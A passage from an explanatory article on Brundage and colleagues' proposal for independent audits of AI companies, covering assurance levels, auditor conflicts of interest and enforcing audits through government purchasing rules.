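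Brundage and colleagues propose audits with access to non-public material, including training processes, computing records and staff interviews. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, gives the auditor more access and relies less on the company's statements. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

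Most launch-post scores don't need an audit, because a paying customer can rerun them. Audits are worth the effort for claims that customers can't test, such as Google's finding that AI hadn't accelerated its research, or a low score on a weapons test, where an auditor could check how hard the company had tried to get a high one.

Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the company they audit pays them and can choose a more agreeable auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and answer to a body that can withdraw their accreditation. They also want people to look for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the audited company. Some of the group work at METR, Epoch AI and other organisations that might do the auditing, so they have an interest in the proposal too, though the stricter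 rules would bind their own employers.

None of these schemes has much force while joining is voluntary, because a company with flattering results has little reason to let someone else run the test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules, with the strictest for fields such as health and defence. A large customer doesn't need a new law to refuse to buy from a company that won't be audited.
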